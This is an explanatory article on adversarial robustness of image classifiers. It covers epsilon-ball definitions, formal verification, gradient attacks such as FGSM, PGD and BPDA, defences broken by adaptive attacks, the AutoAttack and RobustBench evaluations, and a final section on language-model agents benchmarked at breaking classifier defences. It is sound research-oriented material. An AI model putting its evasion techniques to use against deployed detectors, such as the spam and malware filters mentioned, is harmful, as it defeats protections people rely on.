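# Adversarial examples and robustness within an epsilon-ball: definition, attacks and formal verification

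## What it means for a classifier to be robust within a ball

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a list of sensor readings, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts to fit a set of labelled examples. In many of these networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the class. *Lecture 11*, from MIT course notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after faint noise is added. Such an altered input is an adversarial example. A classifier is robust at an input if no change up to a stated size produces one.

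To test or prove a robustness claim, one first has to define what counts as a change of label and how to measure the size of a change to the input.

### Scores and the margin

A classifier computes one number for each class, its score, and outputs the class with the highest score. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j at input x, and y for the class that the original input receives. The margin at any other input x′ is the score of y minus the highest score among the remaining classes:

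m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x′)

Suppose a digit classifier gives an image a score of 4.1 for "7", 3.2 for "1" and less for every other digit. The margin, which is the score for "7" minus the highest other score, is 0.9. Altering the image changes all the scores at once, and the label stays "7" as long as the margin stays above zero. At zero, "7" ties with another class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) counts a tie as a changed decision, which is the cautious choice.

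### Four measures of a change

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each feature of the input, so that x′ = x + δ. A norm gives the size of δ as a single number. The examples here use a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is the format of MNIST, the dataset on which much of the research began.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δ_i|. Limiting it to ε lets every pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. With ε = 0.1, all 784 pixels may brighten or darken by a tenth of the full range at once. Much smaller changes can still alter the predicted label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, changed the label that the image network Inception v3 gave to a photograph by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

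The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Bounding it limits the combined change across all pixels. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, and so does shifting all 784 pixels by 1/28 (about 0.036) each.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change of one pixel from black to white again has size 1, but a change of the same size spread evenly over the whole image now shifts each pixel by only 1/784. Small ℓ1 changes therefore tend to be concentrated in a few pixels. As Hein and Andriushchenko note, the extreme case is a change to a single feature.

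The Hamming distance, also written ℓ0, counts the features that differ, regardless of how much they differ. With a limit of 3, an attacker can change any three pixels to any values. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels differs. Hamming distance is also the natural measure for Boolean inputs, where the only possible change is to flip a bit. If a malware detector reads twenty yes-or-no facts about a program and an attacker can flip at most two, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible inputs, including the original. Hamming distance is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double the number of features changed. The definition of robustness needs only a distance, however, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state it for any distance in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

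The epsilon-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes the ball for two features as a square under ℓ∞, a circle under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1. At equal radius the diamond lies inside the circle and the circle inside the square, so a proof of robustness within the square also covers the circle and the diamond. The Hamming ball of radius 1 is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through x.

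The ball can include invalid inputs, such as images with pixels darker than black, so researchers usually keep only the valid part. This is easy for ℓ∞ because each pixel gets its own interval, which *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) gives as max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). A pixel at 0.05 with ε = 0.1 may take any value from 0 to 0.15. There is a separate dispute over whether any of these balls captures what people mean by "a small change", and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which distance is best.

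### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε: label(x′) = label(x)

where d is whichever distance one has chosen. The word "local" matters. The statement concerns one ball around one input and is silent about every other input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts it with global robustness, which would require the same of every input's ball. On a continuous range of inputs no classifier that uses more than one label can meet that demand, since some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes. What people do in practice is check the balls around a set of test inputs and report the share that pass.

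The formula compares the classifier's label for x′ with its label for x, which may be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at x, a proof of robustness guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues, among others, use the true label in the definition instead. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels x correctly, but a classifier that mislabels x fails the second one even without a perturbation.

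Algorithms mostly use two other, equivalent forms of this condition. The first is that the smallest margin in the ball is positive, so a verifier can minimise the margin over the ball and check the sign of the result. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) formulates verification this way and notes that finding the exact minimum for a neural network is NP-hard.

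Robustness can also be defined by distance. A classifier is robust at x exactly when the nearest input with a different label (or a tie) is further than ε from x. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the distance to that input the minimum adversarial distortion. They also point out that binary search can find it using a tool that returns only yes or no for a fixed ε. If the classifier is robust at 0.1 but not at 0.2, the next value to test is 0.15, and each further test halves the remaining interval.

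### The linear classifier, worked exactly

The minimum margin over the ball is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two classes. Its margin at x is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature, and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, whatever x is. The minimum is therefore the margin at x plus the most negative value of w·δ that the ball permits.

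In the ℓ∞ ball the features do not compete for budget. Each δ_i can use its full allowance in the harmful direction, −ε·sign(w_i), and lowers the margin by ε|w_i|. Together they lower it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w; Mądry and colleagues derive the same shift with the sign reversed. In the ℓ2 ball the worst perturbation points straight against w and costs ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. In the ℓ1 ball each unit of budget spent on feature i buys a drop of |w_i|, so an attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, and the loss is ε times the ℓ∞ norm of w. One formula covers all three:

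min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of w·(x + δ) + b = w·x + b − ε‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·u| over all u with norm at most 1. The table gives an example with w = (3, −4), b = 1, x = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, where the margin is 4.

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst change | Lowest margin | Distance to the boundary |
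|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.5, +0.5) | 0.5 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (−0.3, +0.4) | 1.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, +0.5) | 2 | 4/4 = 1 |

The last column is the margin at x divided by the dual norm of the weight vector. With more than two classes, Hein and Andriushchenko do this division once for each rival class, using the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and take the smallest result. The calculation is just as easy for Boolean features with a Hamming limit of k. The largest possible drop in the margin is the sum of the drops from the k most harmful single flips, leaving out any flip that raises the margin.

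The ℓ∞ row also shows why inputs with many features are fragile. With 784 weights of size 0.1, moving one pixel by 0.1 shifts the margin by only 0.01, but moving every pixel by 0.1 in its harmful direction shifts it by 7.84. Brau and colleagues use the linear classifier as their example of a model that anyone can certify exactly but that may still have a tiny robust radius.

### A network with two hidden units

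Neural networks escape the formula because they bend. The commonest source of the bend is the ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z): it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network already shows the difficulty. It has two inputs and two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and two classes. Class A always scores c, a constant, and class B scores h1 + h2. The original input is (0, 0), where both units output 0 and the network chooses A. The margin is

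m(x1, x2) = c − h1 − h2

and the ball is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the square on which x1 and x2 each run from −1 to 1.

No single weight vector describes this network across the square. Moving from the centre to (−1, 0) leaves both units at 0 and the margin at c, while moving to (1, 0) switches both units on and lowers the margin to c − 2. An exact verifier proves that this is the lowest margin in the square by checking the on and off cases of the two units. The network is therefore robust for c = 2.5, where the lowest margin is 0.5, but not for c = 1.5, where it is −0.5. In the second case, (1, 0) is an adversarial example because class B scores 2 there and class A scores 1.5.

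The distance form gives the same results. The hidden units contain no constant terms, so their outputs scale in proportion to the square, and the lowest margin at radius r is c − 2r, which reaches zero at r = c/2. This radius is 1.25 for the first network, outside the ball, and 0.75 for the second, inside it. The choice of norm makes no difference here because (1, 0) lies at distance 1 from the centre under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1.

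### One point to refute, every point to prove

With c = 1.5, evaluating the network at (1, 0) is enough to show that it is not robust. Someone who tried only (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) would find margins of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that it is. About 86 per cent of the square keeps its label, but robustness requires every point in the square to keep it.

When c = 2.5, no finite list of test points is enough by itself to prove robustness, because the square contains infinitely many points. Digital inputs are finite in number, but there can still be too many to test one by one. If the digit image is stored in 256 grey levels and each pixel can change by at most two levels, a pixel that is not close to black or white has five possible values. For 784 such pixels there are 5^784 combinations, a 548-digit number. To cover them all, a proof has to reason about whole regions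 of inputs at once.

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Most attacks are heuristic, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that they can miss adversarial examples that exist. A successful attack therefore proves that the classifier is not robust within the ball, but a failed one does not prove that it is, although repeated failures by strong attacks are some evidence of robustness.

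### Verifiers and their verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius and tries to determine whether the classifier is robust within the ball of that radius around the input. It returns "robust", "not robust" (with an adversarial example as proof) or "unknown", which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) encodes as 1, −1 and 0. According to the paper, a verifier usually proves robustness by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. If the bound is positive, the smallest margin is too, so the classifier is robust. A bound of zero or less is inconclusive, because the smallest margin may still be positive.

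SuperSimple, a tool entered in this year's edition of the field's annual competition, is a bare version of the whole procedure (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It first runs an attack. If the attack finds nothing, it computes a quick lower bound and then a tighter one. If neither bound suffices, it returns "unknown".

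A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when an adversarial example exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the classifier is robust. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "robust" leaves no case undecided. In the literature, "complete" often means both sound and complete. Computing the exact minimum of the margin gives both properties, as *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* explains, while computing a lower bound gives only soundness.

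In practice, a complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer. Tjeng and colleagues stopped theirs after 1,200 seconds per input, and they say that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Given more time, however, it will resolve more cases.

A loss of soundness is worse, since the user cannot see it. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs and searches for their extremes. The range it finds lies inside the true range, so it can miss a violation just outside the range it found. Its developer describes the resulting "no counterexample" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition scores a correct verdict of either kind at 10 points, "unknown" at 0 and an error at −150. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the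 one that reports a violation, because a single input is enough to prove it. However, a false "robust" verdict can go unpenalised if no other tool finds the counterexample.

### Bracketing the true figure

For a classifier as a whole, the quantity of interest is true robust accuracy: the share of inputs that it labels correctly and at which it is robust. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. For larger ε it is usually out of reach, and researchers approach it from both sides. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that a given set of attacks fails to break. It can only be too high, since a better attack might break more. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and a sound verifier proves robust. It can only be too low, since a better verifier might prove more. On any given test set, then,

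certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

A figure for inputs in general also carries the usual sampling error, because the test set is finite.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, show how wide this gap can be and how to narrow it. (They call the verified share "empirical robust accuracy", the reverse of the usage above.) For an MNIST network under ℓ∞ perturbations, they put the upper limit at 48 per cent, while a slow verifier alone certified 22 per cent. They then ran a fast verifier first and used the slow one only on the remaining inputs, counting an input as certified if either proof succeeded. The certified share rose to 36 per cent, and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. The network was unchanged, so those 14 points of apparent fragility had come from the verifier.

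For a single input, a successful attack also gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a proof of robustness gives a lower limit. On small MNIST networks under ℓ∞, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower limits from incomplete verifiers of the time were less than half the true distance.

Sometimes the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy meet. For one small convolutional network, trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues obtained a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every image in the MNIST test set. The exact robust accuracy was 95.62 per cent. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the slope of the score function, had left 95.89 per cent of the images correctly classified, and the best earlier certificate covered 94.18 per cent. The attack had missed adversarial examples for only 27 of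 the 10,000 test images, but its error was larger at larger radii. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the attack gave a robust accuracy of 60.78 per cent, while the exact value was 51.02 per cent.

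## 2004 to 2026: attacks as tests of robustness

Spam filters were the first classifiers that people attacked systematically. Spammers had to alter a message enough to pass the filter while keeping its advertisement. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which every change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer. They computed the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets a message past a filter whose workings the spammer knows. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed an attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones get through, and proved that this is enough against a linear filter. If the features are yes-or-no facts and every change carries the same penalty, the attacker can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries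 needed grows polynomially with the number of features.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, used gradients to find attacks. If a classifier's score varies smoothly with the input, its gradient (the list of slopes, one per feature) shows which small change lowers the score fastest. An attacker can make such changes repeatedly while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. They used this method to evade detectors of malicious PDF files and to make a digit classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They found that the search can stall where the score is flat, so they added a term that pulls it towards inputs resembling the harmless class.

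### Adversarial examples in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied the idea to deep image networks and introduced the name "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the network label x + r as l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

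c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to l, and c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, and searched over c for a change just large enough to give the wrong label.

For every network and image they tried, the search found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They made AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

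Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes at causing errors. On MNIST digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing a classifier on noisy inputs therefore reveals very little about its worst-case performance.

The examples also carried over from one network to another, a property called transfer. Images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3 per cent error rate in a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. Transfer lets an attacker who cannot see inside a classifier train a substitute, make examples that fool it, and use them against the original.

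### One step along the sign of the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the input space that random sampling almost never hits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation, that the networks behave too much like linear functions. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε can shift the score by εmn, as in the 784-pixel calculation in the first section.

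"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the ℓ∞ norm because of how digital images store brightness. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm expresses exactly this condition, because the norm measures the largest change to any single pixel.

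The argument from storage precision justifies only very small budgets. A well-known demonstration on the network GoogLeNet stayed within that limit, using ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. For MNIST, however, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, on the different grounds that the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and people can still read digits altered that much. The budgets that later became standard, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for colour photographs, also exceed the storage precision.

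The attack itself follows from the linear calculation in the first section. Let L(x, y) be the network's loss on input x with correct label y, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to x. Close to x,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

As before, the worst ℓ∞ change uses every feature's full allowance, which gives the gradient-sign attack, usually abbreviated FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

It needs a single gradient, which costs about as much as one step of training. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the true worst case. For a neural network it is exact only as far as the linear approximation holds. The error rates in the paper were nonetheless very high:

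| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Its pixel values in this experiment were on a different scale from MNIST's. The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6 per cent before the attack. The maxout network's wrong answers on MNIST had an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

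The gradient-sign attack works whichever theory of adversarial examples is right, but the linearity explanation behind it has held up less well. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, so *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its gradient-sign counterpart share a region. They do not, and the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts that adversarial examples were found to form dense regions instead of isolated points, which counts against the pocket theory. A third account holds that networks rely on features that do predict the label but that tiny changes can destroy.

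### Many steps with projection

A network that bends can defeat a single long step. The obvious remedy is to take many short ones and recompute the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(gradient of L at x_t) )

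Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each feature to the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε and to the valid pixel range. The name includes "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, and the tester can repeat it from several such points (these repeats are called restarts) and keep the worst result.

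### The attack on the example network

The two-input network from the first section, with c = 1.5, shows how much an attack's result depends on its starting point. The ball is again the square around (0, 0) in which both inputs range from −1 to 1, and it contains the adversarial example (1, 0). Let the loss be h1 + h2 − 1.5, the negative of the margin, so a positive loss means the label has changed.

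At the centre, both ReLU units receive an input of exactly 0, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. Software usually sets the slope there to 0, which makes the gradient of the loss (0, 0), so the gradient-sign attack returns the input unchanged. PGD started from the centre never moves either. If the slope were set to 1, the gradient would be (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), and a single step of length 1 would land on (1, 0). The network is equally fragile in both cases, but whether the attack succeeds depends on the convention.

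Now start from a random point. The diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles of equal area, and the gradient has a constant sign within each:

| Triangle containing the start | Units switched on | Sign of the gradient | Where PGD ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | (1, 0) | on the right edge |
| Top | h1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Bottom | h2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Left | neither | (0, 0) | at the start |

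Every point on the right edge, including its two corners, has a margin of −0.5, so the first three cases succeed. An attack with α = 0.25 that starts at (−0.3, 0.5) has an initial margin of 1.3. Its next four points are (−0.05, 0.75), (0.2, 1), (0.45, 1) and (0.7, 1), with margins of 0.8, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.2. Once the second input reaches 1, the projection holds it there. The margin is negative after the fourth step, so that point is an adversarial example.

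In the left triangle, where x1 ≤ −|x2|, the loss is flat, so the attack stays where it started. A uniform random start lands there a quarter of the time, so k independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)^k. This probability is 25 per cent for one start, about 0.1 per cent for five and less than one in a million for ten.

A tester can calculate these odds only after mapping the whole network, which would make an attack unnecessary. On the robust version, with c = 2.5, all ten restarts also fail, so the tester again reports that no adversarial example was found. On other networks, the attack could be much more likely to miss an adversarial example. If the flat region filled 99.9 per cent of the ball, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that a thousand restarts would all fail.

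### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack to make training data. At each step they gave equal weight to the original images and to gradient-sign versions made for the network's current parameters. This reduced a maxout network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two kinds of noise.

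These figures concern the one-step attack only. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at larger radii learn to resist the narrow set of examples the attack produces and have no robustness against PGD. They set out what training should aim for in a single formula, with θ standing for the network's weights:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

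The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights as if the altered images were the training data. This procedure is known as adversarial training. Danskin's theorem shows that such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

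If the inner maximum is small everywhere, no attack within the ball can succeed, so Mądry and colleagues wrote of a guarantee. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. As evidence that the bound is close, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Final losses do not always cluster this way. In the example network they take two widely separated values, 0.5 for the starts that succeed and −1.5 for those that stall.

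Their results show how the measured robustness of a network depends on the attack. The MNIST network faced ε = 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 network 8/255:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Gradient sign, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as used in training (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

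By comparison, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network dropped from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent under the one-step attack. Robustness also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label.

### Defences that passed weak tests

Adversarial training is slow, and between 2015 and 2020 researchers published many defences that needed less computation. For most of them, the researchers reported an experiment in which attacks failed. Better attacks later broke a large share of these defences.

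Defensive distillation was among the first defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network on the softened probabilities of another and reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5. Carlini and Wagner (2016) raised it to 100 per cent by computing gradients from the network's scores instead of its probabilities. Older attacks had stalled, as PGD does in the left triangle of the example, because the training made the scores far larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. With two classes and a margin of 1,000, for instance, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of about e^(−1000), which a 32-bit number cannot represent. Carlini and Wagner later broke ten methods meant to detect adversarial inputs rather than classify them correctly.

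Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, owed their results to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, using a different method for each kind of flawed gradient. If a defence first rounds or compresses the image, an operation without a usable slope, the attacker runs that step unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on flawed gradients.

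An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. By 2020 many researchers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, but these attacks often missed weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

Later work has shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight or ten at once. The number of unsound defences is therefore probably higher, since some may stand unrefuted only because nobody has spent a week trying to break them.

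### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two people attacking the same defence may get different figures. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size as it goes.
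- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss built from ratios of score differences. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, which removes the trick behind defensive distillation.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary between two classes instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

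The last one guards against flat regions. On the example network, an attacker who guesses corners of the square at random succeeds half the time, because both right-hand corners are adversarial. The flat triangle does not hinder this attack.

*RobustBench* reports that when AutoAttack's developers ran it on published defences, they measured lower robust accuracies than the original papers had reported in almost all cases. The software documentation includes a demonstration on one network and 50 CIFAR-10 images. Simple PGD left an accuracy of 58 per cent, the first Auto-PGD attack reduced it to 54 per cent, and the second reduced it to 52 per cent.

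In 2020 Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that evaluates models with AutoAttack. It accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, produce deterministic outputs and do not run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The rules exclude some ideas that might work, but without them a defence could much more easily appear robust against a fixed set of attacks when it is not.

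Even with the rules, the fixed test sometimes overestimates robustness. RobustBench therefore accepts outside attacks and ranks each model by its best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure anyone has obtained. For example, one network with a "neural ODE" block scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on cut this to 64.20 per cent.

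MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to an already robust network, raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An adaptive attack using BPDA then reduced it to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original network's score. A second network's accuracy rose from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94 per cent under the adaptive attack. On this evidence, MeanSparse made AutoAttack less effective without making either network more robust. Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still lists the uncorrected 75.28 per cent as the record.

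Many papers also test on fewer images or with fewer attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images and part of the AutoAttack suite, and its results are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* uses 1,024 images. At an accuracy near 70 per cent, a sample of that size has a sampling error of nearly three points either way, which is more than the gap between first and third place on the leaderboard.

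### The record and the limits of scale

In April 2026, the best known robust accuracy on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 73.71 per cent, for a network that labels 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The network that Mądry's group released scored 44.04 per cent, and an ordinary network scored zero. These figures are upper limits, and for most entries nobody knows how far they lie above the true robust accuracy. One exception is a small network trained for provable robustness, which has an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24 per cent.

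Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the record in 2024, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image, which makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as usual. They also used 300 million synthetic images, whereas the real CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images.

They also asked how far more computing power could take the method. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of various sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula for the loss. For images of perfect quality it reduces to

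L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. Converted to accuracy, that floor corresponds to about 90 per cent. Getting close to it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their record network needed a little over 10^21, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of nearly a billion. The exact ceiling deserves little trust at that distance. The conclusion that scale alone gives slow returns is safer, since it rests on the slope of the curve within the range they measured.

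In a small trial, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated human accuracy under AutoAttack at around 90 per cent. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap to 100 per cent accuracy therefore exists because the epsilon-ball contains some images that should get a different label.

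Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared all 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard with conventionally trained ones. On average, the robust networks classify 87.49 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 12 percentage points below the best conventional network and 7.6 points below conventional networks of the same or similar design. The ten most robust networks are still nearly 6 points below the best conventional network.

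### AI agents as attackers

Automation is an obvious answer if the main weakness of attack-based evaluation is that nobody has time to attack each defence properly. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well language models can carry out these attacks. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image-classifier defences with public code and found 51 implementations they could run, from 46 papers. They added 24 tidy reimplementations from a self-study course. An agent, which is a language model that can write files and run programs, gets a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the permitted ball. It succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy falls below half of its original value.

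In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the real code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. The model's predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 13 per cent of the real defences. Attacks cost between about 50 cents and four dollars per defence.

The results at each of the agents' four stages show where they got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. The one-step attack worked on 13 of those and the many-step attack on 11. The biggest causes of failure were old or tangled code and operations with no gradient, which had also misled human evaluators in 2018. When a gradient existed but did not point in a useful direction, the agent never found a way to fix it. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of the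 TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

The version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at the ICML conference later in 2025 reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37 per cent of them and 87 per cent of the exercises. Models have improved greatly at programming since then, so these numbers probably understate what an agent could do at the end of 2026. However, a success on the benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to simplify a defence or guess its settings.

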